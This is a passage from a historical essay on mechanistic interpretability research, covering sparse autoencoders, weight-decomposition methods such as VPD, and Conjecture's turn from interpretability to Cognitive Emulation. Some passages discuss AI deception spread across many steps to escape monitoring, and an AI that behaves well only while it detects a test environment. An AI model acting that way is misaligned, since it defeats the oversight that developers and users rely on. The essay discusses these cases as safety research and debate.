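Sharkey, who had by then co-founded Apollo Research, treated these as problems that better autoencoders could fix. His agenda *Sparsify* (2024) judges any description of a network by its accuracy and length, and rejects polytopes because they make descriptions much too long. It reports early work with Braun and others on autoencoders trained to preserve the activations and outputs of later layers, instead of just reconstructing one layer's activations. These autoencoders needed fewer features to explain the same amount of the network's performance. Ordinary autoencoders had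 therefore been using features to represent things that mattered little to the output, so the first doubt was at least partly right.

Sharkey planned to use transcoders to describe interactions. Transcoders resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. A chain of them could form a "decompiled" network that calculates with features directly. Sharkey hoped researchers could build one within about a year and a half, but said they would first need a satisfactory way to decompose attention. Attempts to do this so far included a design that worked in a toy model.

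One commenter on *Sparsify* was prepared to bet against its plan, predicting that mild changes to autoencoders would not yield short, understandable explanations that recovered more than 75 per cent of the training compute of a model's components. On this measure, an explanation recovers 50 per cent if a model rebuilt from it performs as well as the original did halfway through training.

By January 2025 Sharkey was also pursuing a different approach. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Sharkey and colleagues from Apollo, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other institutions, concluded that the field's methods needed both conceptual and practical improvements. In the same week, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) listed the conceptual objections to dictionaries in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. Larger dictionaries split features, so no dictionary seems to supply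 the basic units. Sparsity may be a poor proxy for interpretability. A dictionary also treats its features as separate items and doesn't explain why the direction for Einstein lies close to those for physics and Germany. Braun and colleagues proposed decomposing the network's weights instead of its activations.

### Decomposing the weights

All of a network's weights, written out in a row, form one long vector. Braun and colleagues look for a set of vectors that add up to it, each holding the weights of one mechanism. They want each input to need as few of these vectors as possible, and each vector to be as simple as possible. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in a single mechanism, the weights involved may lie in several layers but still form one vector. Removing that vector should change what the network does only when it uses that fact.

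Unlike a dictionary, the method cannot keep producing finer parts, because the parts have to add up to the original weights. It also suggests defining a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism.

The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models with small errors. The hardest model calculated 100 functions with 50 neurons split between two layers, and more of its recovered parts mixed two functions than in the single-layer version. The method was impractical for larger models because every part took up as much memory as the whole network, and finding the right answer often took extensive tuning.

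*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), by Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, made it cheaper by splitting each weight matrix $W$ into much simpler pieces:

$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each piece measures how far the incoming activation points along $v_c$ and writes that amount of $u_c$ to the output. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so they can cover mechanisms that act on features in superposition. The method also no longer relies on gradients to estimate which pieces matter, since gradients are often a poor guide to the effect of removing a piece.

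*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to a complete language model. Sharkey and several of the others had by then moved to Goodfire. In the paper's version, called adversarial parameter decomposition or VPD, a second network estimates which pieces are needed for each token. An adversary then switches the remaining pieces partly or fully on or off, in whatever combination changes the output most, and training penalises that change.

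This strict test discourages needless splitting. Suppose a network has one mechanism for copying a number, and a decomposition divides it into two identical copiers, one for English text and one for French. On English text, only the English copier counts as needed. When the adversary also switches on the French copier, the output doubles and the decomposition fails.

Their model had four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD found about 10,000 active pieces in the model's 24 weight matrices, and an average token needed 205 of them. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In contrast, the number of features transcoders used grew roughly in line with dictionary size.

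VPD also made progress on attention. Many models have a head that mostly attends to the previous token, and researchers usually treat that head as the mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues traced the behaviour to one pair of pieces spread across several heads. Removing the pair's contribution destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly. This is direct evidence for Sharkey's doubt about heads. However, the two pieces are active on 97 and almost 100 per cent of tokens, and a comment under the announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* concedes that VPD would struggle to separate several circuits in one layer that were all constantly active.

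The decomposition is still far from fully explaining even this small model. With all the pieces switched on, the rebuilt model performed as well as the original had after 82 per cent of its training. With only the pieces marked as needed, this fell to 8 to 12 per cent. For comparison, an autoencoder with 16 million features had recovered 10 per cent when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4. On these figures, nobody has come near the 75 per cent in the bet, although the bet concerned autoencoders and VPD rebuilds a whole model at once. A more persistent adversary could also ruin the output by changing only pieces that VPD had marked as unimportant.

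Researchers can avoid the decomposition altogether by training a transformer with most of its weights forced to zero, as OpenAI had done. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines the individual weights of such models. With this approach, researchers don't have to ask whether a learned decomposition reflects the model or the decomposition method's training objective. But sparse training doesn't help with models already trained in the ordinary way.

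### How the doubts have fared

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* found that autoencoders get broadly similar scores on trained and random transformers, which supports the doubt about whether these features belong to the network. A random network has learned nothing, but its activations still carry information about the text it receives, so a dictionary can find elements that respond to recognisable words. A feature with a clear label may therefore reflect the text more than anything the network learned to do. Defenders of dictionaries can point to interventions, such as the one that made Anthropic's model write Arabic, which a random network would not do. The random-transformer result is a good reason to distrust labelling scores, but it does not weaken the evidence from interventions.

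Google DeepMind's interpretability team lowered the priority of its autoencoder research in March 2025, after testing whether the autoencoders' features helped to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Linear probes did better, especially on kinds of prompt they had not been trained on. A linear probe is itself a single direction, fitted to labelled examples, so the result counts only against using dictionaries to find directions. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, whereas a dictionary needs no labels and can turn up unexpected distinctions, as Anthropic's did with base64. That is probably the best argument for continuing to train dictionaries, and Google DeepMind later released a new set, Gemma Scope 2.

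Whether decomposing weights does any better depends on how well it works on larger models. In the post announcing VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues described the approach as more or less ready to use at scale. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tried it on one weight matrix from each of three larger models. They gave a language model four examples that activate one piece of the matrix and one example that activates a different piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.20.

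| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Cao and colleagues' method | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

VPD did no better than chance on the two larger models. On its own small model it had scored about as well as transcoders on a similar test, so the problem seems to be scaling it up. Cao and colleagues suspect that the final output is too distant to be a good training signal for a matrix deep inside a large network. They were testing a rival to their own method, on one matrix per model, and someone with more experience of VPD might get better results.

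Their method learns a sparse dictionary of activations and a decomposition of the weights together, pairing each piece of the matrix with one feature that determines when the piece is active. They also removed pieces from the Qwen matrix to change a chosen feature, and measured how concentrated the effect was on that feature. It was 6.7 times as concentrated as when they removed random pieces, compared with 0.9 times for VPD. In GPT-2 small, they used the method to trace how pieces in different attention heads work together to predict the right name in sentences like the one about Alice and Bob. Sharkey had said that dictionaries leave out this kind of interaction. His doubts about dictionaries were mostly sound, but in the largest models anyone has decomposed this way, the weights became readable only with the help of directions in activation space.

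## The view that interpretability is not the route, and Conjecture's change of course

Sharkey and other researchers disagreed about how to interpret a network, but most expected that doing so would help make AI safe. Connor Leahy, Conjecture's chief executive, came to doubt this, and by March 2023 he was arguing that interpretability would probably do more harm than good by default. A month earlier, the company had adopted a safety plan based on building systems that people could understand from the start.

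### The November retrospective

On 23 November 2022, a week after the survey, Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) published a retrospective on Conjecture's first eight months. They concluded that most of the company's work had not made meaningful progress on alignment, the problem of getting advanced AI to do what people want. Black had also co-written the survey.

In its retrospective, Conjecture judged interpretability research by whether it let people do something concrete that they couldn't do before. The polytope lens failed this test. It offered a new way to think about representations, but nobody knew how to use it to interpret a network, so its practical use was "negligible". The team had also spent too long polishing it. The company had spent months on an essay describing language models as simulators, which experienced researchers had not found helpful. It had also spent several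 months making its research easier for funders to appreciate, which slowed the research.

Leahy and colleagues wanted results that made people say "woah, that really works", a harsh standard that few safety groups could have met. They weren't rejecting interpretability as a field. The interpretability team had recently switched from long projects to quick experiments, and had learned more in the last two months than in the first six. They promised new results within a month or so, and the sparse autoencoder report, which did better on their own test, followed in December.

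Conjecture planned to work in short cycles throughout the company and to publish sooner, even when the work was imperfect. It would also develop products under a separate brand, Lemma Labs, because it thought the money available for alignment research could not support its plans. It promised not to build models beyond the state of the art for these products. It would replace its range of research bets with one unifying agenda because funds were limited. This agenda still included mechanistic interpretability, along with research tools, work on understanding language models, and epistemology, which for Conjecture meant studying how alignment research should proceed.

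Nanda strongly supported publishing short experiments, and agreed that Conjecture had not yet reached the hard core of alignment. Another reader, Ben Pace, worried more about the products. He thought the company might need three to five years of concentrated effort to become profitable, and would lose its focus on alignment in the meantime. Alex Flint remarked that people who made real progress on alignment had usually thought about the problem for a long time, and asked how Conjecture would choose what to do in a two-week sprint. Short cycles seem to have suited the sparse autoencoder work, but it is less clear that they suit a problem that nobody yet knows how to break into experiments.

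### Cognitive Emulation

Conjecture announced its new main safety proposal in *Cognitive Emulation* on 25 February 2023. Cognitive Emulation, or CoEm, aimed to build "predictably boundable" systems. Developers could tell in advance what such a system would be unable to do, and could therefore keep it within roughly human abilities without first solving the harder problem of giving a very powerful system the right goals.

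Suppose a city wants an AI to check building plans against its fire rules. It could train one large model on thousands of plans and verdicts, then examine the finished model for anything dangerous. Or it could divide the job into steps a human inspector might take: finding the relevant rules, measuring the exits, comparing the measurements with the rules, and writing a report. A small language model could find the rules, and ordinary software could do the measuring and comparing. An official could read the result of each step. The system also couldn't do much else, unless the language model had learned more than its developers knew.

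Conjecture uses the word "Magic" for computation that works although nobody understands how. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network that has already been trained and is mostly Magic. With CoEm, developers would use as little Magic as possible and keep track of where it is. Conjecture compared this to the programming language Rust, in which programmers must mark code as "unsafe" if it lacks the usual guarantees about memory.

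The two approaches overlap. Some parts of a CoEm system would still be neural networks, and somebody would have to find out what those networks could do. Conjecture also wanted researchers to learn all they could from existing systems before anyone built more capable ones. One commenter guessed that in practice the plan meant a lot of mechanistic interpretability, with researchers explaining one subsystem after another until little Magic remained.

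The proposal aimed to reproduce the steps of human reasoning. Despite its name, it did not involve simulating a brain. Either a neural network or ordinary code could carry out a given step, as long as the step had no hidden side effects. Conjecture wanted systems that were "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Its test was that replacing the people in any scheme with CoEms should not drastically change how the scheme behaves.

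Conjecture wanted to stay within the human range because laws and institutions implicitly assume limits on what one person can do. Society has long experience of keeping harm tolerable within those limits, but none beyond them. Conjecture accepted that a malicious or careless user could still do great damage, and that this approach was a slower path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Once it had bounded systems, it hoped to use them to speed up research on the harder alignment problem.

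Conjecture gave very little technical detail because it believed that most other developers were racing to build the most powerful systems possible. The proposal contained no architecture, experiment or method for calculating a bound. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023), published in July, was slightly more concrete. The company would build libraries of "macros", each performing one human-level task, and use small models trained for specific purposes. It would keep a person involved and build no autonomous agents. These are sensible design rules, but they provide no way to work out what many macros could do together.

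### Objections to the plan

One reader of the proposal said that it massively reduced their expectations of Conjecture. They argued that a small organisation does most good by producing parts that others can use, as Conjecture had with its interpretability and simulator work. They thought CoEm was disconnected from everyone else's research, so it would matter only if Conjecture was extraordinarily successful. Someone replied that nobody knows how to solve alignment, so a plan that is very different and not obviously bad deserves credit even if it is a long shot.

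The objector answered that Conjecture was too late and should have started about seven years earlier to build a competitive AGI from scratch, even one that arrived within five years of the best. Someone then cited the sequencing of the human genome, in which a rival project using new technology started nearly seven years after the first and finished at about the same time. But that rival had a faster method, and Conjecture expected its own to be slower.

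Other commenters doubted that human-like reasoning would be easy to understand. A keen chess player wrote that most of their skill came from an opaque sense of which moves looked good, and that AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, seemed to play the same way. If so, a system that was good at chess for human reasons would be full of Magic. Conjecture had admitted in a footnote that a lot of human intuition counts as Magic, but did not say how it would replace that intuition. Another commenter added that dividing a system into components does not by itself make it interpretable. Somebody has to demonstrate that a particular design is interpretable.

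Another objection concerned scale. One human-level system running at human speed achieves no more than an extra person would. A thousand copies running a thousand times faster could achieve far more, but society has no experience of controlling such a group, and limiting each copy does not limit the group as a whole. One commenter thought that the group would still be less dangerous if it kept something like human values. Another pointed out that the proposal relied on containing the systems, not on their values. The objection about scale is probably the most serious, because Conjecture hoped that CoEms would greatly speed up alignment research, which one extra researcher would not do.

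A commenter with a background in neuroscience liked the general approach but expected it to take 10 to 15 years, while dangerous AI might be less than five years away. The estimate of 10 to 15 years may be too high, since it assumed a project to model the brain's circuits, which Conjecture was not planning. The commenter's main complaint was that Conjecture had no plan to gain the time it would need, and that complaint applies to any slow method.

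Several people could not tell what Conjecture intended to do. One said the post sounded like a wish, not a research agenda. Another asked why anyone would keep a method for controlling AI secret. A reasonable answer is that a method for building useful systems from understandable parts could also help competitors, who might ignore its bounds. But secrecy also meant that outsiders could not reproduce or improve CoEm as they had the sparse autoencoders.

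### Leahy's case against relying on interpretability

Leahy set out his objections to mechanistic interpretability in a talk at MIT in March 2023, and posted a summary on the discussion forum LessWrong that August. He made a technical argument and a political one. The technical argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An advanced AI will interact with its environment and learn as it runs. It will also do much of its thinking outside the network, as a person does with a notebook.
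2. To reason about such a system, researchers therefore need a model of the environment as well as of the network.
3. The system will think about its own thinking, so they also need a model of how it thinks and learns.
4. Mechanistic interpretability studies the network in isolation, so even a complete explanation of the network would not be enough.

One commenter rejected the first premise. They argued that moving data in and out of a network is slow, so an AGI would do better to improve its own network than to rely on outside tools. Leahy strongly disagreed, but called this a crux on which he might be wrong. The evidence favours him. As another commenter noted, AI systems could already write and run their own software and use other companies' systems.

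The argument shows that interpretability cannot be the whole of a safety plan, but not that it has no place in one. Whatever an AI writes in its notebook has to pass through the network again before the AI can act on it, and researchers can examine the activations when it does. A tool that detected deception at that point would be useful even to someone with no model of the notebook. It would be less useful if the deception were spread over thousands of steps and several systems, and no single step or system looked suspicious.

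Leahy's political argument is that interpretability research will, by default, increase capabilities more than oversight. Most of it will help people build more capable systems, he argued, and institutions have neither the structure nor the incentives to forgo those gains and submit to monitoring. The November survey had listed the same dangers, including safety washing, but as risks of research that was worth doing. Leahy thought that, for the moment, they outweighed the benefits. He called the work of Olah's team at Anthropic brilliant, but thought it was currently more useful to companies for safety washing than for reducing the risk of catastrophe.

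Anthropic later used sparse autoencoder features to examine models before release, which is a partial answer because it is a form of oversight. But Anthropic was inspecting its own models, and doing so did not commit it to letting anyone else stop a release. The first premise, about how most findings will be used, is difficult to test. Leahy also said that much of his view followed from poor coordination and from having to publish where competitors could read everything. One commenter suggested sharing results only within a vetted network, then conceded that it would be hard to keep track of members whom AI companies hired away. Leahy's political argument is therefore stronger against publishing interpretability research openly than against doing it.

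### A limit on prediction

*The limited upside of interpretability* reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. A comment under the survey linked to the essay on 17 November 2022, the day after the survey came out. The essay relies on the idea of computational irreducibility. An astronomer can calculate where the Earth will be in millions of years without working through every moment in between, but the only way to learn what an irreducible system will do is to let it run. Ecosystems are often like this, which is why biologists find it hard to predict what an invasive species will do.

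The essay argues that a large neural network interacting with its environment will probably be irreducible too. If so, the most efficient way to predict an AI's behaviour is to run it in the exact environment where people will use it, and studying its circuits offers no reliable shortcut. Simple models can still make robust but limited predictions about complex systems. The essay therefore favours simple safety measures, such as restricting what an AI can do. It cites as a warning the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate the brain from the bottom up, which almost a thousand neuroscientists boycotted and which made little progress.

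A commenter, Erik, gave what is probably the best answer. Nobody can predict AlphaZero's next move without running it, but anyone who roughly understands how it works can predict that it will win. Similarly, researchers might find a computation that checks whether an AI is still in a test environment. They could change that computation's output and see whether the AI started trying to scam people. They would learn something very important about the AI without being able to predict its behaviour in detail. The essay's author agreed that the essay mainly ruled out detailed predictions, but remained somewhat pessimistic about coarser ones.

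Millidge, who had just co-written the survey, also replied, listing reasons why a neural network should be much easier to study than a brain. Researchers know its exact structure, its learning rule and its training data. They can read every activation, change whatever they like, and repeat the experiment on an identical copy. Millidge thought that a single failed project was weak evidence about neuroscience as a whole, which in his experience was advancing at a decent pace. The author accepted that description of neuroscience, but doubted that interpretability would advance fast enough to solve alignment in a short time. By the end they disagreed more about how much time there was than about whether interpretability was possible.

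Their exchange also touched on the idea behind CoEm. Millidge suggested that interpretability would be easier if people designed an AI's architecture by hand, with separate parts for modelling the world, planning and judging outcomes. Researchers could then concentrate on the last two. The author agreed that this would help, but guessed that a system simple enough to predict would be too simple to reach AGI. CoEm has the same problem to a lesser degree, because Conjecture was willing to give up some power in return for bounds.

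### Why Conjecture changed course

In November, Conjecture decided to concentrate on one agenda because it had limited money, and it kept interpretability in that agenda. In December it found that listing a model's features might take more resources than training the model. In February it argued that the usual way of developing AI was intrinsically dangerous, since nobody could say what a new model would be capable of, and that bounded systems were a much simpler goal than aligned ones. Conjecture did not give the December finding as a reason for its change of course, though the dates would fit.

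Leahy and colleagues mentioned the survey only in parentheses, as an overview meant to give the field some common knowledge. Conjecture mentioned neither the survey nor the cost estimate when it proposed CoEm. CoEm resembles the alternative that had attracted the sparse autoencoder team, models without superposition, though this is only a resemblance. Both approaches aim to build something readable instead of deciphering something opaque. The sparse autoencoder team kept working and published its April 2023 update two months after the CoEm announcement.

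Leahy's talk suggests a more plausible motive, since a chief executive who thinks interpretability is likely to be harmful has good reason to move his company away from it. But he gave the talk after the announcement, so it does not establish what he thought when Conjecture made the decision. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, an outside assessment, says the company had recently "pivoted away" from its earlier agenda, which focused particularly on mechanistic interpretability. That description is fair but does not give the reason for the change.

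### Where they went

The survey's three authors all left Conjecture. Sharkey stayed in interpretability, at Apollo Research and then Goodfire. Millidge co-founded Zyphra, which develops its own AI models, and Black joined the UK government's AI Security Institute.

Conjecture kept working on CoEm for some time, and in December 2024 it published a roadmap for what it now called cognitive software. In March 2026 Leahy announced that the Conjecture project was ending. In June the *Our Story* page on Conjecture's website still described a dedicated team building Cognitive Emulation, but the newest article listed there was the 2024 roadmap. The reader who had warned that CoEm would matter only if Conjecture succeeded seems to have been right, whereas the sparse autoencoder work has continued without the team that began it.

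Leahy became US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligent AI. He recently posted on LessWrong about the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in 2026. It is the first American bill to propose such a ban.
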